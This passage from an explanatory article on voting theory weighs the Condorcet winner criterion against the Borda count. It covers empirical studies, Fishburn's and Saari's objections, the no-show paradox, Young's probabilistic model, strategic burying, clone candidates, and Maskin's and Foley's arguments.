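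Fox and Bruyns warn against comparing their rates directly with the 1.1% for instant runoff, because the two studies used different sets of elections. The voters also knew that instant runoff would decide the result. Under a Borda count, some might have ranked fewer candidates or moved a strong rival to the bottom.

Evidence on plurality is less direct. More than half of the 421 elections had a majority favourite, whom plurality would have elected if first choices had stayed the same. It would have failed in others, such as the 2008 election for executive of Pierce County, Washington, where Shawn Bunney had the most first places but Pat McCarthy was the Condorcet winner and won under instant runoff. According to Fox and Bruyns, McCune and McCune found that plurality and one version of the Borda count chose the same winner in only about 76% of American ranked elections. In the rest, at least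 one of the two rules failed to elect the Condorcet winner, if there was one.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) compares the rules on a more varied collection that includes sports results and rankings of cities. A Condorcet winner existed in 86% of these cases. When one existed, instant runoff elected it 94% of the time, plurality with runoff 93%, and plurality and the Borda count 88% each. The rates varied widely by type of data. For the city rankings, plurality elected the Condorcet winner only 46% of the time and instant runoff 60%. The Borda count's lowest rate was 77%, for Formula One races and seasons.

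The largest study so far is the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical Analysis of Ranked Choice Voting Methods*, which covers about 4,000 ranked elections, including some 2,000 political elections in the United States, Australia and Scotland. It also uses millions of simulated elections based on survey data. Overall, it finds that instant runoff and the rules that satisfy the Condorcet winner criterion perform best on a range of measures.

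## Should a Condorcet winner always be elected?

In real elections the Borda count, instant runoff and the rules that satisfy the criterion usually elect the same person. They disagree in profiles like the four-candidate example, where C beats every rival but B collects more pairwise votes in total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among those who favour the Condorcet winner in such cases, and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among those who favour the Borda winner.

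### From two candidates to many

The case for the criterion starts with elections between two candidates. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for these elections, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike and responds to every gain in support. The first two conditions force a tie when the votes are equal, and the third means that a single extra vote breaks the tie. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, adds that plurality, runoffs and the Borda count all reduce to majority rule with two candidates.

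When there are only two candidates, the Borda count elects the majority's choice, as the Condorcet criterion requires, even if the majority cares very little about the choice and a large minority cares a great deal. Supporters of the Borda count and of the criterion therefore both accept majority rule for two candidates. One can object that majority rule ignores how strongly voters feel, but that objection is not a reason to prefer the Borda count.

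To extend the argument from two candidates to larger fields, Dasgupta and Maskin (2019), in *Elections and Strategic Voting*, require that a winning candidate still win if some of the losers drop out. This condition, a version of what economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, is meant to prevent vote splitting. Together with majority rule for two candidates, it implies the Condorcet winner criterion. Suppose X is the Condorcet winner but a rule elects Y. If everyone except X and Y drops out, independence requires Y to win, but majority rule requires X to win because a majority prefers X to Y.

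Applied to a majority cycle, this step would rule out every candidate. In the three-voter cycle, suppose a rule elects A. If B drops out, C beats A by 2 to 1, so independence fails. The same problem arises if the rule elects B or C. No rule that picks one winner in every election can therefore satisfy both independence and majority rule for two candidates, so a supporter of the criterion has to give up independence in at least some elections without a Condorcet winner.

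A supporter of the Borda count can then ask why we should insist on independence at all if we sometimes have to give it up. Dasgupta and Maskin answer with a theorem they proved in 2008. It covers six conditions, including independence and a clear winner, and restricted sets of rankings from which voters' preferences might come. Whenever another rule meets all six conditions on some set of rankings, majority rule does too. If the two rules ever disagree on that set, there is also another set on which majority rule meets all six and the other rule doesn't. Majority rule therefore satisfies independence, along with the other five conditions, on every set of rankings where any rule can.

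The last argument for electing the Condorcet winner is that when another candidate is elected, a majority would have preferred the Condorcet winner. In *Condorcet Voting*, part of the Democracy Reform Primer Series, Foley and Maskin, who proposed Total Vote Runoff after Alaska's election, treat this as violating the principle that the will of the majority should prevail. This objection can't rule out a result by itself, because in a cycle every possible winner would lose to some other candidate head-to-head. It has force when it applies to every candidate but one.

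The majorities that prefer a Condorcet winner to each rival can also consist of different voters, so there may be no single majority that prefers the winner to every rival. In the four-candidate example, 13 voters prefer C to A and 11 prefer C to B, but only six prefer C to both. The five voters who rank A>C>B>D are part of C's majority against B, and the seven who rank B>D>C>A are part of its majority against A.

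### What wins and losses leave out

The strongest objection is that the criterion counts a one-vote win as much as a unanimous one. Fishburn argued this in 1974 using an example with 101 voters and nine candidates. He gave only the number of voters who ranked candidates X and Y in each place, but the following ballots produce his numbers.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 19 | Y > D > E > F > G > A > B > C > X |
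| 31 | Y > D > E > F > G > X > B > C > A |
| 10 | A > X > Y > C > B > G > F > E > D |
| 10 | B > X > Y > C > A > G > F > E > D |
| 10 | C > X > Y > A > B > G > F > E > D |
| 21 | C > B > A > X > Y > G > F > E > D |

Candidate X beats each of the eight other candidates by 51 to 50, so X is the Condorcet winner. Y loses to X by one vote but does far better than X against the other seven.

| | Against each of A, B, C | Against each of D, E, F, G | Against the other |
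|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 51–50 | 51–50 | 51–50 |
| **Y** | 70–31 | 101–0 | 50–51 |

In this example with 101 voters and nine candidates, X is the Condorcet winner, but Y has 50 first places and X has none. Y is in the top three on 80 ballots and X on 30. For every k from 1 to 8, Y is in the top k places on more ballots than X is, so Y outscores X under every positional rule. The Borda scores are 664 for Y and 408 for X, the lowest possible for a Condorcet winner with this many voters and candidates. The 51 voters who prefer X to Y all rank Y immediately below X, while the 50 who prefer Y rank X five or eight places below Y. Fishburn concluded that it isn't always desirable to elect the Condorcet winner.

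The comparison of places is hard to dismiss, but inferring strength of preference from it is less convincing, because a ranking doesn't show how much more a voter likes one candidate than the next. The 21 voters in the last row may like C, B, A and X and detest the other five, starting with Y, while the 19 voters in the first row may find all nine candidates acceptable.

The distance between two candidates in a ranking also depends on who else stands. Suppose that six candidates almost identical to X join the race, and every voter ranks all six directly below X. X gains six points from each of the 101 ballots, and Y gains six from each of the 50 ballots that rank Y above X. The Borda count now elects X, by 1,014 points to 964. No voter has changed their mind about X or Y, but the 51 who ranked X one place above Y now rank X seven places above Y.

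This doesn't answer the objection to electing X. With the original nine candidates, Y still has overwhelming support against the seven others besides X, and a supporter of the criterion must say that this shouldn't matter. The most direct defence is that none of those seven should win anyway, which leaves a choice between X and Y, and 51 voters prefer X while 50 prefer Y.

### Cancelling the cycles

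Saari bases his argument for the Borda count on Condorcet's own example of 81 voters, in which A beats B by one vote, rather than on strength of preference. He divides the ballots into three groups.

| Group | Ballots | Prefer A to B | Prefer B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 10 each of A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B | 20 | 10 |
| Second cycle | 1 each of A>C>B, C>B>A and B>A>C | 1 | 2 |
| The rest | 20 A>B>C and 28 B>A>C | 20 | 28 |

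In each of the first two groups, every candidate is ranked first, second and last equally often. Saari holds that the opinions within such a group cancel out, so the remaining 48 voters should decide. Those voters prefer B to A by 28 to 20, and all 48 prefer B to C.

Any rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must declare a balanced cycle a tie, as it must the three-voter cycle. Maskin's defence of the Borda count relies on the same symmetry. Cancellation requires a further premise, that adding a tied group to an electorate shouldn't remove any of the electorate's winners. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki say a rule "cancels properly" if it meets this requirement for balanced cycles, and they prove that no rule satisfying the Condorcet winner criterion does. The 81 ballots illustrate the conflict. B is the Condorcet winner among the last 48 voters, so under the criterion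 B must win there. If the cycles cancel, B is still a winner when the other 33 voters join. But A is the Condorcet winner of the whole electorate, so under the criterion A must win alone.

The proof establishes a conflict but does not settle which side to give up. A supporter of the criterion can accept that a balanced cycle gives no reason to choose one of the three candidates over the others, but still count it as evidence about how A compares with B. Of the 33 voters whom Saari sets aside, 21 prefer A to B and 12 prefer B to A. If C withdrew, their ballots would contain no cycle, only a majority for A, and the Borda count over all 81 ballots would elect A by 41 to 40. Under cancellation, then, whether these 33 voters' preferences between A and B count depends on whether C runs, though C is a weak candidate, ranked last on 59 of the 81 ballots.

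Cancellation also depends on treating steps in a ranking as equal. In the first cycle, two voters put A one place above B for every voter who puts B two places above A. These preferences cancel only if a gap of two places counts twice as much as a gap of one. Saari can argue that the symmetry of the cycle justifies this weighting, which is a better reason than a guess about how strongly the voters feel. But the symmetry exists only among all three candidates, not between A and B alone.

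Risse defends the Condorcet winner on different grounds. He argues that several methods of combining preferences can be reasonable at once, which he calls the multiplicity thesis. If so, a rule can be reasonable even if it lacks an attractive property of the Borda count. In *Which is better*, Saari (2006) objects that Risse's notion of a "reasonable" method lacks substance. Saari adds that because a Borda score is a sum of pairwise votes, the Borda count can handle cyclic preferences and turns them into a tie. This is true, but it begs the question against anyone who thinks the votes between A and B should count separately.

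### When voting makes things worse

The criterion has another drawback. Suppose that 4 voters rank A>B>C, 3 rank B>C>A, 1 ranks C>A>B and 3 rank C>B>A. Plurality with runoff eliminates B, and C beats A in the runoff by 7 to 4. If two of the A>B>C voters had stayed home, A would have been eliminated instead and B would have beaten C by 5 to 4. Those two voters prefer B to C, so they got a worse result by voting. Fishburn and Brams described this effect in 1983 and named it the no-show paradox.

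A rule that satisfies the criterion would have prevented the harm here, because B is the Condorcet winner with or without the two voters. Positional rules never produce the no-show paradox, because an added ballot that ranks X above Y gives X at least as many points as Y and so can't move Y ahead of X. But Hervé Moulin proved in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* (1988) that with four or more candidates, every rule that satisfies the criterion produces the paradox for some set of ballots.

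The theorem applies to rules that always pick a single winner, breaking ties if necessary, and that work for electorates of different sizes. Moulin's proof needed 25 voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) gives a proof that needs only 12, found with a program that checks whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. For four candidates and at most 11 voters, the program found a rule that satisfies the criterion and under which no one ever gets a worse result by voting.

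One of their arguments uses up to 17 voters and is short enough to follow by hand. It can start from these ten.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A > B > D > C |
| 3 | B > D > C > A |
| 3 | C > A > B > D |
| 2 | D > C > A > B |

There is no Condorcet winner, so the criterion allows any result. Assume that the rule satisfies the criterion and that no voter ever gets a worse result by voting than by staying home. Suppose first that the rule elects A or B.

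1. Two voters with A>B>C>D arrive. Neither may end up with a worse result than before, so the winner is still A or B.
2. If the winner is now A, let three voters with A>C>B>D arrive. A is their favourite and must continue to win. But C now beats each rival by 8 to 7, so the criterion requires C.
3. If the winner after the first step is B, let five voters with B>A>C>D arrive. B must continue to win. But A now beats B and C by 9 to 8 and D by 12 to 5, so the criterion requires A.

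Both cases lead to a contradiction. If the rule elects C or D at the start, the same argument works after swapping A with D and B with C, which leaves the ten ballots unchanged. So at some point a new voter must have made the result worse for themselves by voting. Adding more candidates doesn't avoid the contradiction, since they can go at the bottom of every ballot, where a rule with both properties never elects them.

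Allowing ties only raises the number of voters at which the conflict begins, to 17 if voters judge a tied result by their favourite among the winners and to 14 if they judge it by their least favourite. With three candidates, minimax with a fixed tie-break avoids the paradox altogether. The conflict with reinforcement starts earlier, and *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) shows that it is unavoidable with eight or more voters, though some versions of minimax avoid it with fewer.

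How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Suppose a group of voters who share the same ranking prefer X to Y, but their arrival changes the winner from X to Y. If X was the Condorcet winner without them, X still beats Y after they arrive, so Y can't be the Condorcet winner. Under a rule that satisfies the criterion, the paradox can therefore occur only if at least one of the two elections, with or without the group, lacks a Condorcet winner. Very few real elections do, so the paradox should be rare, although a close election can have a Condorcet winner with the group and a cycle without it.

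The available counts of no-show paradoxes are for instant runoff. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (2024) reports a documented case in two of 361 elections. That figure can't be used to estimate how often the paradox occurs under minimax or Black's rule, where it arises on different ballots. Even when it does occur, voters could exploit it only if they knew the other ballots almost exactly. Moulin's theorem is therefore better evidence of unfairness in principle than of a practical reason to stay at home.

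### Votes as evidence

So far the ballots have expressed preferences, but Condorcet also thought of voting as a way to discover the truth, as when a jury decides whether a defendant is guilty. In *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), H. P. Young reconstructed this side of his work as a problem in statistics. Young assumed that the candidates have a correct order of merit, which the voters don't know. For each pair, every voter picks the better candidate with the same probability p, which is greater than 1/2, and the errors are independent. The problem is to find the order that is most likely given the ballots.

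If each judgement is right with probability p, each additional pairwise vote that agrees with an order multiplies that order's likelihood by p/(1 − p). The most likely order is therefore the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes. Any Condorcet winner comes first in it, because moving that candidate above the one ranked just ahead always gains more agreements than it loses.

But the most likely order doesn't always begin with the candidate most likely to be best. To find that candidate, we add up, for each candidate, the probabilities of all the orders that put that candidate first. The five-voter profile that the Borda count gets "wrong" (three A>B>C and two B>C>A) shows the difference. If all six orders are equally likely beforehand, their likelihoods are in the following proportions.

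| Order | Votes that agree | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 11 | w¹¹ |
| B > A > C | 10 | w¹⁰ |
| B > C > A | 9 | w⁹ |
| A > C > B | 6 | w⁶ |
| C > A > B | 5 | w⁵ |
| C > B > A | 4 | w⁴ |

A>B>C is always the most likely single order. But B comes first in the second and third most likely orders, and A's other order, A>C>B, is far down the list. A's probability of being the best candidate is proportional to w¹¹ + w⁶ and B's to w¹⁰ + w⁹, which gives the following probabilities.

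| Chance that a judgement is right | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40.2% | 43.8% | 16.0% |
| 60% | 47.4% | 46.5% | 6.1% |
| 70% | 62.0% | 37.4% | 0.5% |

B, the Borda winner, is more likely than A, the Condorcet winner, to be the best candidate when voters are right less than about 59.4% of the time. Above that rate, A is more likely to be the best.

Young's general result is that the Borda winner is the most likely to be the best candidate when p is close enough to 1/2. Then w is close to 1, and w raised to the power k is roughly 1 + k(w − 1), so only the average number of agreements matters. Across the orders that put X first, every vote for X over a rival agrees with the order, and votes between the other candidates agree half the time on average. The Borda winner has the highest average because it receives the most pairwise votes in total. With more reliable voters, the most likely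 order dominates the sum, which favours the Condorcet winner.

The number of voters matters as well as their reliability, p. In Condorcet's profile with 81 voters, the Borda winner is more likely than the Condorcet winner to be the best candidate only if p is below about 51.5%. With thousands of voters, the range of p above 50% in which the Borda winner has this advantage can become very small.

The model supports either side only as far as its assumptions hold. It assumes that a voter is as likely to misjudge which of two nearly equal candidates is better as to confuse the best with the worst, and that voters' errors have no shared source, such as a misleading newspaper report. It also assumes that there is a correct answer, which suits a panel diagnosing a fault better than an electorate with conflicting interests.

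### Burying a rival

All these arguments assume that the ballots are sincere. But voters can bury a strong rival of their favorite by ranking it lower than they honestly would. Suppose that three voters rank A>B>C and two rank B>A>C. The Borda count elects A by 8 points to 7. If the two voters move A to last place, A falls to 6 points and B wins with 7. The ballots now match the earlier five-voter profile, so we can't tell from them alone whether B has real support against C or two voters have lied about A.

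A rule that satisfies the criterion elects A either way, because three of the five voters rank A first. More generally, voters who prefer Y to the Condorcet winner X already rank Y above X, so lowering X further doesn't change the contest between them. To defeat X, they have to make X lose to a third candidate and then hope that the rule for resolving cycles elects Y.

Voters can often get a result they prefer by ranking candidates insincerely. In the four-candidate example, a rule that satisfies the criterion elects C if everyone is sincere. If three of the seven voters who rank B>D>C>A move C below A, A beats C by 11 to 10, there is no longer a Condorcet winner, and Black's rule elects B. Under minimax, four of them have to do this for B to win. Under the Borda count, B wins if everyone is sincere, but four of the six C>B>D>A voters can elect C by putting B last.

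Foley and Maskin work out a larger case from Alaska's House election of August 2022. They give 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, and divide the remaining points equally among unranked candidates. Using rounded percentages of voters, the Borda scores are 211.5 for Begich, 200.5 for Peltola and 188 for Palin. About 25.5% of voters ranked Peltola>Begich>Palin. If nearly half of them (12% of all voters) had ranked Palin second instead, Begich's score would have fallen to 199.5 and Palin's would have risen to 200, so Peltola would have won. Black's rule would also have elected Peltola, because Palin would have beaten Begich, completing a cycle.

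The manoeuvre is risky. At 13%, Palin would have had 201 points, and both the Borda count and Black's rule would have elected her, the last choice of the voters who buried Begich. Minimax and Baldwin's rule would have elected Peltola at both 12% and 13%. In this election, burying would have been safer under those two rules than under the Borda count, so satisfying the Condorcet criterion does not by itself protect a rule against burying.

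Foley and Maskin therefore recommend resolving cycles with a rule that Maskin developed with R. Robinette. The rule counts the kinds of ballot that rank each candidate first, ignoring any kind cast by fewer than 4% of voters, and drops the candidate with the fewest kinds. A centrist's supporters tend to divide over their second choice, while the supporters of a candidate at one end mostly choose the centrist second. After the burying in Alaska, Palin would have had two kinds of ballot and the others three each, so the rule would have dropped her, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 46 to 43. The rule's resistance to burying depends on preferences being close to single-peaked.

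Dasgupta and Maskin support this preference for pairwise voting with a more general result. They show that if voters' rankings, true or false, come from a set that can't produce a cycle, majority rule gives no group of voters a reason to lie. With three candidates, and with no candidate whom everybody always ranks first or always ranks last, the Borda count is the only other rule that can offer this protection while meeting their basic conditions of fairness and decisiveness. But Maskin reports that the Borda count does so for essentially only one set of rankings, a single cycle such as A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, where majority rule can fail to produce a winner.

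### Adding a similar candidate

Parties can also influence an election through nominations, even when all voters are honest. Dasgupta and Maskin give an example in which 45% of voters rank X>Z>Y and 55% rank Y>X>Z. A majority ranks Y first, but the Borda count elects X. If Z drops out, Y wins. Z is directly below X on every ballot, so X's party could have secured X's victory by nominating Z as a slightly less popular version of X.

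More copies make the effect stronger. Suppose that a share q of voters prefer X to Y, and the rest prefer Y. If k copies of X are ranked directly below it on every ballot, X averages k + q points per voter and Y averages (k + 1)(1 − q). X wins if q is greater than 1/(k + 2), so it needs just over a third of the voters with one copy and just over a tenth with eight. A similar candidate therefore helps the original under the Borda count, whereas under plurality it takes votes from the original.

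A rule that satisfies the criterion elects Y in all these cases. A copy placed directly below the original can't beat it and has the same results against everyone else, so adding the copy doesn't change which existing candidate, if any, is the Condorcet winner.

Without a Condorcet winner, the protection depends on the rule. In the three-voter cycle, Copeland's rule declares a three-way tie. If a copy of A enters directly below A, then A and C have two wins each and B has one, so B no longer ties for first. The copy doesn't change the minimax result, because each original candidate's worst defeat stays the same.

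### Maskin's two positions

Maskin has since used the same 45–55 example to defend the Borda count. He objects to the independence condition in the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. That condition requires that a group's ranking of X and Y depend only on how each voter orders those two. If the 45% changed from X>Z>Y to X>Y>Z, no voter would have changed their order of X and Y, but the Borda winner would switch from X to Y. Maskin thinks a rule should be allowed to do this. Nobody ranks Z first, so Z isn't splitting anyone's vote, and Z's position may indicate how strongly the 45% prefer X to Y.

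His argument for the last point is statistical. It assumes an observer who knows a voter's ranking but has no other reason to distinguish the three candidates. If the voter values them at 10, 6 and 0, the difference between X and Y is 10 when Z is in the middle and 4 or 6 when Z is at either end. The same pattern holds for any three values, so on average the difference is larger when Z lies between X and Y.

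Maskin therefore weakens Arrow's condition. He allows the group's ranking of X and Y to depend also on how many candidates each voter puts between them, but on nothing else about the other candidates. Plurality still violates this weaker condition. In one of his examples, 40% of voters rank Trump>Kasich>Rubio, 25% rank Rubio>Kasich>Trump and 35% rank Kasich>Trump>Rubio. Trump wins under plurality. If the 25% move Rubio from first to last, Kasich wins, even though no voter has changed the order of Kasich and Trump or the number of candidates between them.

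The main theorem states that the Borda count is the only method of ranking candidates that meets this weaker condition along with several others:

- It works for all profiles and treats voters alike and candidates alike.
- It responds positively when a candidate gains support.
- It is continuous, so a tie can't appear or vanish in isolation as the shares of voters change smoothly.
- If separate groups of voters produce the same strict ranking, the candidate at its top also comes first when the groups combine.

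The last condition is much weaker than reinforcement. Copeland's and Baldwin's rules meet it, so it is compatible with the Condorcet criterion. But it isn't redundant, because Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that meet Maskin's weakened condition and other standard requirements but are far from the Borda count. Maskin's theorem also assumes a continuous mass of voters and a complete ranking of the candidates. He leaves open how far the theorem extends to a finite electorate, or to rules that only choose a winner.

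The argument about strength of preference matters more to the dispute over the criterion than these technical limits do. It holds for an observer who can't tell the candidates apart. But when a copy is deliberately nominated, everybody knows that Z resembles X. A voter who ranks X>Z>Y reveals little about the distance from X to Y, because Z would be next to X anyway. Maskin's reasoning is most persuasive when a group adopts its rule long before anyone knows the options, and least persuasive when parties choose the options with the rule in mind.

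That difference helps explain why Maskin also advocates Condorcet voting for political elections. In defending the Borda count, he notes that even someone who would ignore strength of preference in politics may want to consider it in welfare economics, where the "candidates" are policies. He and Foley accept that the Borda count always produces a winner, reflects strength of preference and favours compromise, but they prefer Condorcet voting because they consider the Borda count too vulnerable to strategic voting.

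Foley and Maskin's main political argument concerns moderates who don't stand because they expect to lose. Rob Portman, a traditional Republican, didn't seek re-election to his US Senate seat in Ohio in 2022. Their "educated guess" is that he would have won 16% of first choices in a three-way race, against 46% for the Republican J. D. Vance and 38% for the Democrat Tim Ryan. Plurality and instant runoff would both have elected Vance. But they think Portman would have beaten Vance by 54 to 46 and Ryan by 60 to 40 in head-to-head contests.

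If Foley and Maskin are right, studies of past ballots understate how much the choice of rule matters, because the Condorcet winner may be missing from the ballot. The case also tests how far people accept the criterion, since 84% of voters would have preferred somebody else to the winner. Foley and Maskin propose an open primary that sends three candidates to the general election, where voters would mark their choice in each of the three pairs and first choices would not appear on the ballot. They acknowledge that research has not yet established whether voters would embrace such a system, or how serious strategic voting would be in practice.
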